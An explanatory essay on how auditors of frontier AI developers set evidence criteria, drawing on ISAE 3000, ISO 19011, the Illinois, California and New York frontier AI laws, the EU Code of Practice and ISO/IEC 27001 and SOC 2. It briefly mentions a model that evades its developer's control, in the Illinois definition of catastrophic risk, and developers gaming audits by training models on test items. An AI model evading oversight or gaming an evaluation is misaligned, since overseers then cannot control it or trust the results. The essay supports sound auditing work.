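# Setting the Evidence Criteria for a Frontier AI Audit

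## What audit criteria are and why they are set in advance

In a frontier AI audit, an independent outside party uses non-public information to check a frontier developer's safety and security claims and practices. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The auditor collects records and test results from the company and compares them with a list of requirements, called the audit criteria. Without these criteria, the auditor could describe the company but would have no basis for a verdict on it.

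Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their own minimum standards for internal safety controls are due.

### The basic terms and a small example

The most general definitions come from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. The guidelines define audit criteria as a "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared". Audit evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence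 with a criterion, and it indicates conformity or nonconformity. The auditor reaches the audit's conclusion after considering all the findings together.

An evidence threshold is the kind and amount of evidence an auditor must have before finding that the developer meets a criterion.

An imaginary developer claims that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its newest model out of the company. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. The claim is too loose to audit because it doesn't specify which servers it covers, over what period, or whether an administrator may approve their own request. The auditor therefore writes a criterion: from January to June, every transfer of weights out of storage was approved by two authorised people other than the requester, and the system blocked any attempt without both approvals.

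The next step is to set the threshold for evidence. The auditor must extract the full transfer log itself, read the access settings on every server that holds the weights, and try to make a transfer with only one approval. An interview with the head of security would not be enough. The log, once extracted, lists 40 transfers. Of these, 38 have two approvals, and the other two went through with one during an outage in March. The auditor's own attempt fails, as it should. The finding is nonconformity, because the criterion covered every transfer. Whether two lapses in 40 should alter the overall conclusion is a question of materiality, the size at which a departure would change what a reader of the report decides.

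Had the criterion been "the developer maintains strong controls over its weights", the same log could have supported either verdict.

The example is what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. They also want auditors to evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards, even where the developer has made no claim. For verification, the auditor can use a more precise version of the developer's claim as the criterion, but for evaluation the auditor has to find a criterion elsewhere.

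### Requirements on the developer and rules for the auditor

Audit criteria are requirements for the developer, while auditing standards are requirements for the auditor. For example, "Two people must approve each transfer" is a criterion, and "The auditor must document its procedures so that another auditor could repeat them" is an auditing standard. People often confuse the two, partly because the word "standard" is used for both. Brundage and colleagues use it both for the expectations companies should meet and for the quality of the auditors' work.

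ISO 19011 is guidance for auditors. So is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), known as ISAE 3000 (Revised). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for professionals who check things other than past accounts, such as a sustainability report or a statement of legal compliance. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as the foundation for the main sections of the American attestation standards. AEF-1 is an early standard of this kind for frontier AI, and it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication.

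None of these documents sets a requirement for how dangerous a model may be or how well a company must guard it. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its auditor worked to ISAE 3000, and a reader would learn something about the auditor's care and independence but nothing about how demanding the criteria were. The IAASB does require the auditor to judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. If they are not, and nobody will change them, the auditor may not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then may not cite the standard in its report.

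Sources differ on whether evidence thresholds belong in the audit criteria. The IAASB treats the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) and its appropriateness (its quality) as matters for the auditor's professional judgment, separate from the criteria. Brundage and colleagues include them in their predefined criteria, "describing what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, security ...". Writing thresholds down makes sense in this field because nobody has as much experience confirming that a model lacks a dangerous ability as financial auditors have confirming a bank balance. It still helps to state the requirement and the threshold separately, because a developer may meet a requirement while the auditor lacks the evidence to establish it. The honest result is then "could not determine", which a merged criterion tends to turn into a pass or a fail.

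### The tests of a suitable criterion

The IAASB lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have. The failing examples in this table are invented.

| Test | What it requires | A frontier AI criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the report's intended readers make decisions | The developer publishes a safety article every month |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Misuse tests cover the public product and skip the less restricted version that staff use |
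| Reliability | Different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results | Safeguards are robust |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | The model passes whichever benchmark the developer selects after testing |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the results | The model scores below 4 on an internal scale that nobody outside has seen |

Reliability probably matters most in practice. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, devised a test for laws and regulations that helps identify such descriptions. Wording is too vague to use alone if two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared. "Appropriate testing before release" is too vague because a developer that ran automated tests for a week and one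 that paid experts to attack the model for three months could both claim to have done it.

The choice of criterion can determine an audit's verdict, even when the criterion is reliable. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by counting repeat purchases within three months. The two may reach different conclusions about the same firm. A frontier AI auditor could similarly measure safeguards by the share of harmful requests a model refuses or by the hours a skilled attacker needs to get around the refusals, and a model might do very well on one measure and poorly on the other. So it matters who chooses the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

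How much checking a criterion needs also depends on its origin. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, as long as they are relevant to what readers need to know and nothing indicates that they are unsuitable. ICAEW calls these established criteria and warns that even they may need adapting. Its example is ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, which someone has to convert into company-specific control objectives before an auditor can give assurance on it. The presumption doesn't cover criteria written for a single engagement, so the auditor has to examine those on their merits. Many of the criteria a frontier AI auditor needs are of this kind, at least for now, so a good deal of an early audit is work on the criteria themselves.

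Two further IAASB rules matter for a young field. The first is that the suitability of criteria does not depend on the level of assurance. By the same reasoning, a criterion too vague for the most demanding of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose is also too vague for the least demanding. The second is that where suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor may audit that part and make clear that the report does not cover the rest. A sound audit of how a developer guards its weights would be respectable even if it gave no opinion on whether the model is safe.

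### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* has nearly fifty authors from universities, policy institutes and organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Some of them would be well placed to sell the audits they propose. This matters for the paper's argument for more auditing, but less for its proposals about criteria, which mostly describe work that hasn't been done yet.

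They propose that every frontier AI audit should apply predefined criteria. Auditors may draw these from regulation, international standards, industry best practice and the company's own commitments. Where those give too little guidance on an emerging risk, experts should write supplementary criteria. Most of this is conventional. ISO's list of criteria for auditing management systems of any kind also includes standards, company policies and legal requirements, and ISO says auditors may use them separately or in combination. The exception is the call for experts to fill the gaps, which reflects the immaturity of the field.

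Brundage and colleagues also concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of criteria exists for frontier AI. These are separate problems, since principles that everyone accepts may be too broad to audit against, and a detailed checklist written by one organisation may not be accepted by any other. They assign the job of developing, testing and refining the criteria jointly to companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies.

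The criteria have to cover safety, security and risk management, and each needs different evidence. Safety concerns what the systems do, whether through deliberate misuse or unintended behaviour, and the evidence comes largely from testing models and their safeguards. Security concerns the protection of assets such as weights and user data from theft or tampering. The evidence includes logs, access settings and attempted break-ins, and auditors can draw on an established profession of security testers. Risk management concerns how the company identifies dangers, who decides what to do about them, and whether staff follow the written policy, so the auditor reads governance records and interviews people.

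Passing one of these does not mean passing the others. A company can follow its risk procedure exactly and still release an unsafe model, or have hardly any procedure and release a safe one by luck. Safety criteria seem the hardest to write. The IAASB observes that evidence about the future tends to be less objective, and a claim that a model is safe is largely a prediction about how it will behave with users and in settings that no test has covered.

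According to Brundage and colleagues, good audit criteria should allow comparison between audits, adapt as the technology changes, and rest on technically valid measurement. The criteria should also have legitimacy across jurisdictions because stakeholders were involved, leave little room for gaming, and promote real safety over bare compliance.

Comparability is close to the accountants' test of reliability, and legitimacy serves roughly the same purpose as a recognised body's transparent process. Technical validity requires more than reliability, because every auditor might get the same score from a test that measures the wrong thing, or that measures the right thing in conditions unlike real use. Resistance to gaming has no direct counterpart among the five IAASB tests. An AI developer can train its model on the test, whereas a company preparing for an ordinary audit can tidy its files.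 Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that once a metric becomes a compliance target, people optimise for the metric and neglect the outcome it was meant to measure.

The five qualities conflict with one another. Criteria have to stay the same for results to be comparable, but they also have to keep up with a technology that changes within months. Brundage and colleagues propose durable goals and evolving practices. In the example of the weights, the goal that no one person can take them would last for years, while the rule about two human approvals might be replaced by a better one. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because each change of practice makes results harder to compare from year to year.

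Disclosing the criteria can also make an audit easier to game. The IAASB requires that the intended readers have access to the criteria, but a developer who can read a criterion can tailor its system to it. The sensible compromise is to disclose the requirement and keep the test questions private. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, retain or train on the auditor's evaluation materials without consent.

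### Why the criteria come before the evidence

Suppose the auditor in the example had read the transfer log before writing the criterion. It would have seen 38 proper approvals out of 40, and someone might have suggested a pass mark of 95 percent, which sounds reasonable but is exactly the rate in the log. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state their questions, metrics and conditions for success before they know any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to find a lenient reading persuasive. The paper warns that overly flexible standards invite companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

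There are also practical reasons to set criteria in advance, and they may matter as often. An auditor that has not settled the criteria does not know which records to request, and the records may be gone by the time it does. The IAASB lists the timing of the auditor's appointment and the company's document retention policy among the causes of missing evidence. The auditor also needs to know the criteria to decide whether to accept the job. If it accepts and then finds the criteria unsuitable, the IAASB expects it to consider withdrawing. If it continues, it must give a qualified conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. When several developers hire different auditors, readers can compare the results only if the pass marks were set before the auditors saw the files.

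One objection to setting criteria in advance is that an auditor knows least about a company at the start. Brundage and colleagues take this seriously. They want auditors to choose their own methods and measures of success rather than having to validate an approach the company selected. They also want auditors to widen their scope when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope can let a company honour its commitments in form while leaving the serious risks unexamined.

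These freedoms are compatible with criteria set in advance as long as the auditor changes only how it looks for evidence, not the standard the evidence must meet. After finding the two lapses in March, the auditor in the example may check more servers, interview the staff on duty and extend the period under review, but it may not rewrite "every transfer" as "95 percent of transfers". The IAASB's rules are similar. An auditor that finds signs of a material misstatement must investigate further, but it may not agree to change the terms of the engagement without reasonable justification, and it may not disregard evidence it gathered before the change. Failing to obtain enough evidence for a stronger form of assurance does not justify switching to a weaker one.

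## Turning legal duties into criteria

An auditor looking for criteria usually starts with the law, because the developer has to obey it anyway and the IAASB presumes that criteria taken from law are suitable. But legislators write for companies and courts, and one sentence of a statute can contain several duties and some terms with no settled meaning. The auditor has to break each sentence into statements that can be checked against records.

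Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but does not require developers to have a safety framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028.

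### One clause, step by step

Section 10(a) of the Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when the developer decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. An assessment here is a study of whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and a mitigation is any measure that makes a catastrophe less likely.

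The auditor can divide the clause at its verbs, since each creates a duty with its own evidence.

| Duty | What must exist | What the developer must do | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish | A passage on these reviews that covers both outside release and extensive internal use | Keep the passage on its website where visitors can easily find it | Dated copies of the web page for the whole period |
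| Implement | A reviewer or committee with a written procedure | Appoint the reviewers and give them the procedure before the first decision it governs | Appointment records, the procedure's version history, interviews with the reviewers |
| Comply with | A review for every release and every extensive internal use | Finish each review before making the decision | The release system's own log and, for each entry, the assessment, minutes and approval |

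The Act does not explain how implementing differs from complying. The table uses a distinction that auditors in most fields make between a control that exists and one that people use every time.

The last row is the hardest because the auditor has to detect skipped reviews. A skipped review leaves no minutes, so the safety team's folder of minutes will look complete even if some reviews never happened. The auditor has to start from the system that gives customers and staff access to models, list every release in its log, and look for a matching review for each.

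Suppose a developer releases four models in 2028 and also gives an unreleased model to 900 of its engineers. Its framework commits it to completing a safety committee review before any such decision. The auditor finds minutes for all four releases, but in one case the committee met on 9 June and the log shows customers using the model on 7 June, which is a deviation. The unreleased model has no minutes at all. Whether this matters depends on whether 900 engineers amount to extensive use, a term the Act leaves undefined. The auditor can use the framework's definition if it has one. Otherwise, the auditor should settle on a working definition before seeing the usage figures and disclose it in the report.

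This clause requires a timely review but not a sound one, so the developer would have complied even if the committee had approved a model based on a few careless tests. Like nearly all of Section 10, the clause is procedural, meaning that it obliges the developer to take a step. A substantive duty would oblige the developer to reach a result, such as safeguards that withstand a skilled attacker for a stated number of hours.

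### What the Illinois auditor has to find

The framework and audit duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total. A company that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor.

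The Act's definition of catastrophic risk limits the subject further. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An auditor would therefore have no ground in the Act to object if a framework ignored harms that build up across thousands of small incidents.

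The statute confines the audit to "the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10. Levi and colleagues and Cooley both describe it more broadly, as a check on compliance with the Act. An auditor can meet the Act without looking at the deadlines for reporting incidents to the state (Section 15), the annual disclosure statement (Section 18) or the protection of whistleblowers (Section 20). But the developer's framework has to cover how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the developer has to comply with that framework, so a promise there to notify the state within two days becomes a criterion.

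NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) errs slightly in the other direction, describing the audit as a check on whether the developer follows its own published framework. Section 10 also contains duties that apply whatever the framework says:

- The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
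- It must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, in machine-readable form.
- It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

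The first three duties are easy to turn into criteria. To check the 30-day rule, for instance, the auditor decides which changes to the framework were material and then compares two dates.

The overall verdict requires much more judgment. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither phrase. It seems better to decide in advance which criteria allow no failures than to count how many duties the developer met, since it could meet 39 out of 40 and fail the one that should have stopped a dangerous release. A single failure to complete a required risk assessment before deployment, for example, would rule out substantial compliance. The auditor could tolerate and report a few lapses on other criteria, such as listing every language a model supports.

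The auditor must also explain each deviation and its rationale, and recommend improvements where applicable. If the developer skipped a review because it had to replace a faulty model within hours, the report should give that reason and still record the skipped review as a deviation. How the auditor writes this part matters to the developer, because failing to comply with its own framework exposes it to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The penalty clause does not contain the word "substantially", so an auditor could find substantial compliance and, in the same report, list deviations for which the state's Attorney General might sue.

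Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. An auditor should expect some developers to route sensitive safety reviews through their lawyers. The Act does not mention privilege, so before the work starts, the parties need to agree on which documents the developer may withhold and what the auditor will conclude about a criterion if the only proof that it was met is in those documents.

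The Act also requires "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying out its duties. A board resolution would prove designation, but empowerment is harder to prove. Perhaps the best evidence would be an occasion when the responsible person delayed a release and was not overruled. If no such occasion arose, the auditor can ask who can overrule that person, whether overrulings are recorded, and whether the person has enough staff to do what the framework assigns. The Act contains no benchmark for good controls, so the auditor has to take one from a non-legal source and name it in advance.

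#### Access and timing

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as limits on note-taking and copying or a requirement to read documents on its premises. These rules protect real secrets, but they make the auditor's work hard to check afterwards. The two sides could agree that the auditor will at least record each document's title, date, version and digital fingerprint. The Act does not mention interviews or tests on the model itself, so an auditor whose criteria depend on either would be wise to put the right to them in the contract.

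Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive redacted copies. If the criteria appear only in passages the developer redacts, readers cannot tell what the verdict means, so the auditor should draft criteria that can be published unredacted.

The statute does not set the period an audit must cover or a date for delivering the report. Since the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, an early audit may cover only a few months of Illinois records. The auditor should state the period in each criterion.

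#### The missing auditing standards

The third party must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules all bind the auditor, not the developer.

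The first of them drew the heaviest criticism. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" ordinarily means the profession's rules for auditing financial statements, and the Act identifies no equivalent for AI. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, submitted its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) in May. The testimony called the duty impossible to meet because frontier model safety has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the delay until 2028 gives everyone time, that the law itself will push people to develop the expertise, and that the state agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

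NetChoice is partly right, but it does not separate general assurance standards from standards for judging model tests. General standards such as ISAE 3000 already exist, and an auditor can use them today to check minutes and publication dates. The field has no agreed way to decide whether a test of a model's dangerous abilities was good enough, but Section 10 seldom requires the auditor to decide that. NetChoice also attacked the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of risk to children based on severe emotional distress, neither of which is in the enacted Act. The Act does keep "meaningful human oversight", but only in the definition of catastrophic risk, where it helps determine which dangers the framework must address.

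The criteria may also come from federal rules. The Act directs the state agency to designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter, if they also require independent audits. A developer may then declare that it will comply through those rules, so the auditor has to find out which route the developer has declared before writing the criteria. Levi and colleagues report strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers, so this choice may come up in practice.

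### The same template in California and New York

Illinois took most of Section 10 from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate frontier models, and then convened experts to propose an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". SB 53 followed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that under SB 53 companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims.

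The main provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists the same ten subjects for a framework as Illinois does. It also includes the yearly review, the 30-day rule, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements, but it does not require an audit.

New York adopted nearly the same text after a longer process. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 and then rewrote it. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Wiley. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, legislators dropped the original audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

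The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, whereas California and Illinois require it only to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording might help an auditor, but the Act does not define "in detail". An auditor could take a criterion from ICAEW's test for vague wording and treat a description as not detailed if two materially different practices would both fit it. The amended Act also has a section on rulemaking authority, so state officials may eventually define how much detail is required.

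An auditor should take the wording of the criteria from the statutes, not from commentary. Levi and colleagues write that New York set its threshold for catastrophe at 100 people and applies its law only to models with computing costs above $100 million. The amended text sets the threshold at 50 people and has no cost test.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a de facto national compliance standard. Evidence an auditor collects for Illinois will therefore cover most of what the other two states require, although some thresholds and reporting deadlines differ. Two of the states largely copied the first state's law, so the three laws are not independent endorsements of the ten subjects.

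#### Why a duty to follow a framework decides so little

All three laws specify which subjects the developer must write about but let the developer decide what to say about them. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to thresholds for dangerous abilities. A company would satisfy the statute whether it set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice modest help with a pathogen or at the point where the model could run the whole project alone. The developer must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and it could comply by describing one in which it seldom uses them.

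The duty to comply can then penalize the developer that tests more. One developer might promise to have outside experts attack every model for three months before release, but stop after ten weeks on one occasion. Another might promise "appropriate testing" and run an automated test overnight. The first would have deviated from its framework and could face a penalty, while the second would have complied. An auditor who reported only these verdicts would be accurate but would mislead almost everyone about which developer tested more thoroughly.

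Companies could respond by promising less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights finds that several labs already publish commitments too vague to audit. For example, a statement that "we may also seek" input from outsiders gives an auditor no way to tell whether the lab kept the commitment. An auditor who finds such a passage can report that the developer published something on the subject, as the law requires, but that the passage contains no commitment anyone could check. The auditor should not read a firm promise into it.

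The ban on false statements, which Illinois includes in the audited section, reaches further than the other duties. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards prevent users from getting useful help with a biological weapon. The auditor cannot determine from the framework whether that claim is true. A workable criterion would be that whenever the developer made a public statement about catastrophic risk during the period, it already had evidence supporting the statement as worded. The auditor would collect statements from model documentation, blog posts and public testimony, and compare each one with the test results staff had when it was made.

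All three laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the dates matter. A failed test in September does not make a claim from March unreasonable. The rule against false statements is still the closest the state laws come to a substantive test of safety. A cautious developer can reduce but not eliminate its exposure by claiming less, because it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

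### The European Code of Practice

European rules are much more detailed. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes a way to meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures.

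The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in August 2025, so a company that signs can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show this another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission has had power since 2 August 2026 to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them for breaching the Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach. An auditor can use the Code as firm criteria for a company that signed it and as a benchmark for one that did not.

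The security measures are the easiest to audit. A signatory must define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including its own insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. An appendix lists protections, such as a secure register of every device and location that holds the model's weights. The auditor can compare the register with what is on the network. A signatory may replace many of the listed protections with others that achieve the same objective. The auditor then has to judge whether the substitutes achieve it, which takes more skill than checking items against a list but is ordinary work for security testers.

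An auditor can also check fairly easily whether a model report exists and has the required contents. The signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report has to explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions are unusually helpful because they give the auditor a list of events to look for, written by the people who know the model best. If one of these events has occurred, the signatory should have revisited its conclusion.

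The Code requires model evaluations to use methods that are at least state of the art. Tests must be reproducible, measure what they are supposed to measure, and produce results that hold outside the test. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, has to match what realistic misusers could manage. An auditor can check reproducibility by running a test again. "State of the art" is harder to check because its meaning changes every few months and experts disagree about it. The phrase keeps the Code from going out of date, but each auditor has to say what it meant on the day of the test, and two competent auditors might well give different answers.

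The Code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Both exceptions can leave good records for an auditor, who can, for example, read the call, see who answered and ask why the company turned them away. The auditor will find it difficult to compare the two models' safety, since the comparison may depend on the evaluation that the company proposes to skip.

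The Code comes closest to a substantive rule in its provisions on risk acceptance. For each systemic risk, a signatory company must define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one above the level the model has reached. It then applies a safety margin to allow for error, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. No American state requires a company to reach such a finding before releasing a model. But the company still chooses the tiers, the margin and the meaning of "acceptable". An auditor can establish that the tiers exist and are measurable, that the tests put the model below the relevant tier, and that the company applied its margin. The Code gives no standard for judging whether the company put that tier in the right place.

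The Code's measures are still largely about process, but they specify it much better than the Illinois law does. Under the Illinois clause on reviewing assessments, the committee could approve a model after careless tests and still comply. A Code signatory that did the same would breach the measure on evaluation, and the auditor could cite the failure to reproduce a result or a weak attempt at elicitation. Unlike Illinois, however, the Code does not require a single independent audit of the whole framework.

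### How much the law should specify

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants American states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Auditors have strong reasons to support this. If each developer sets its own pass mark, audits cannot show which company is safer, and the company that promises least passes most easily. Legislators also have a better claim than a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear. If the developer decides, an audit only confirms that it stayed within a limit nobody else agreed to.

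The opposing view is that nobody yet knows enough to write the standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later, firmer laws would need. Even the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that safety benchmarks remain contested.

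Freezing a test method in law is dangerous. If a legislature in 2024 had required models to score below some figure on a named test of biological knowledge, developers would still be running that test, whether or not it measured a model's ability to help an attacker.

This objection is strongest against rules that name a test. It is weaker against rules that name an outcome and leave the method open, but those can be hard to audit, as NetChoice pointed out when it attacked "unreasonable" risk: "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?" If the law gives no number, two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. If it does give one, the auditor has to measure very small probabilities of events that have never happened, and there is no generally accepted method for doing so. A substantive duty can therefore be impossible to audit, while a routine procedural duty in Section 10, such as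 publishing a change within 30 days, makes an excellent criterion.

Lawmakers could also let someone else set the standard. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, each following its own plan for keeping risk acceptable. Criteria could then change without a new statute, but developers could look for the most lenient certifier. The state could prevent this by holding all the plans to a common minimum, though someone would still have to write that minimum. AB 1405, another 2025 California bill, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment might have helped buyers find a competent auditor, but it would not have given the auditor criteria for judging whether a model is safe.

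The most promising compromise is probably to make developers commit to something measurable without fixing the measure in law. The European tiers work like this. In a sentence or two, a state could add a similar requirement to the existing template that each threshold in a framework name the ability it covers, the evidence that would show a model has reached the threshold, and what the developer will do then. An auditor could check all of that now. A weak threshold would still pass, but readers could see that it was weak and compare it with a competitor's, which they cannot do with a promise of appropriate testing.

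## Using international and technical standards

The Illinois Act has no benchmark for internal controls, but published standards can supply one. Committees of engineers, auditors and company representatives write these standards for any organisation that wants to adopt them, and an auditor can use many of the requirements with little rewriting.

A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as a lock or an approval step. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is a good example of how standards present controls. It gives each control a number, a short specification and a list of steps for the auditor. For control AIS-04, on secure development, the auditor obtains a full inventory of the models the company built or changed during the period and checks it against the logs of training runs, which can reveal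 a model that the company left out. The auditor then samples the models and looks for each one's security test reports and repair records. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor has to work out such steps alone.

Standards also define their terms, and the older ones have a record of use. Auditors have certified companies against the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 since 2005, so they know what a proper review of user accounts looks like. A developer that disputes a finding is then disputing common practice rather than one auditor's opinion. Standards for AI have a much shorter record of use.

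AIS-04 also has a weakness common in such standards. It requires the auditor to confirm that each sampled model underwent adversarial testing before release, but it does not set a result that the model must achieve.

### Information security: ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to run a management system for information security. Managers assess the risks, choose controls, check that staff apply them, correct failures and repeat the cycle. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, including limits on privileged access, separation of conflicting duties and logging. An organisation may omit a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. The certification auditor reads that statement and the risk assessment, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

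SOC 2 is the American accountants' equivalent. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria, and a licensed accountant examines the company's controls against them. Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the examination covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type 2 report is more useful to a frontier AI auditor than an ISO certificate because it lists each control, the accountant's test and any exceptions. For example, the auditor might learn that two of 25 former employees kept their accounts for a week after leaving.

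Under both standards, the company chooses many of its own controls, and neither specifically requires two people to approve a transfer of model weights. A developer whose chief administrator could copy the weights without anyone else's approval might therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, if it had assessed that risk and its managers had accepted it. A frontier AI auditor could rely on the certificate to reduce its own checks of staff screening or software updates, but would still need a separate criterion for protecting the weights, perhaps based on the security levels that experts have written for them.

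The certificate may also cover the wrong part of the company. For example, a developer could certify the service it sells and leave out the research cluster where it trains its next model. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain any SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirm that their scope includes the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. This check takes little time and will sometimes show that a certificate has no bearing on the model weights.

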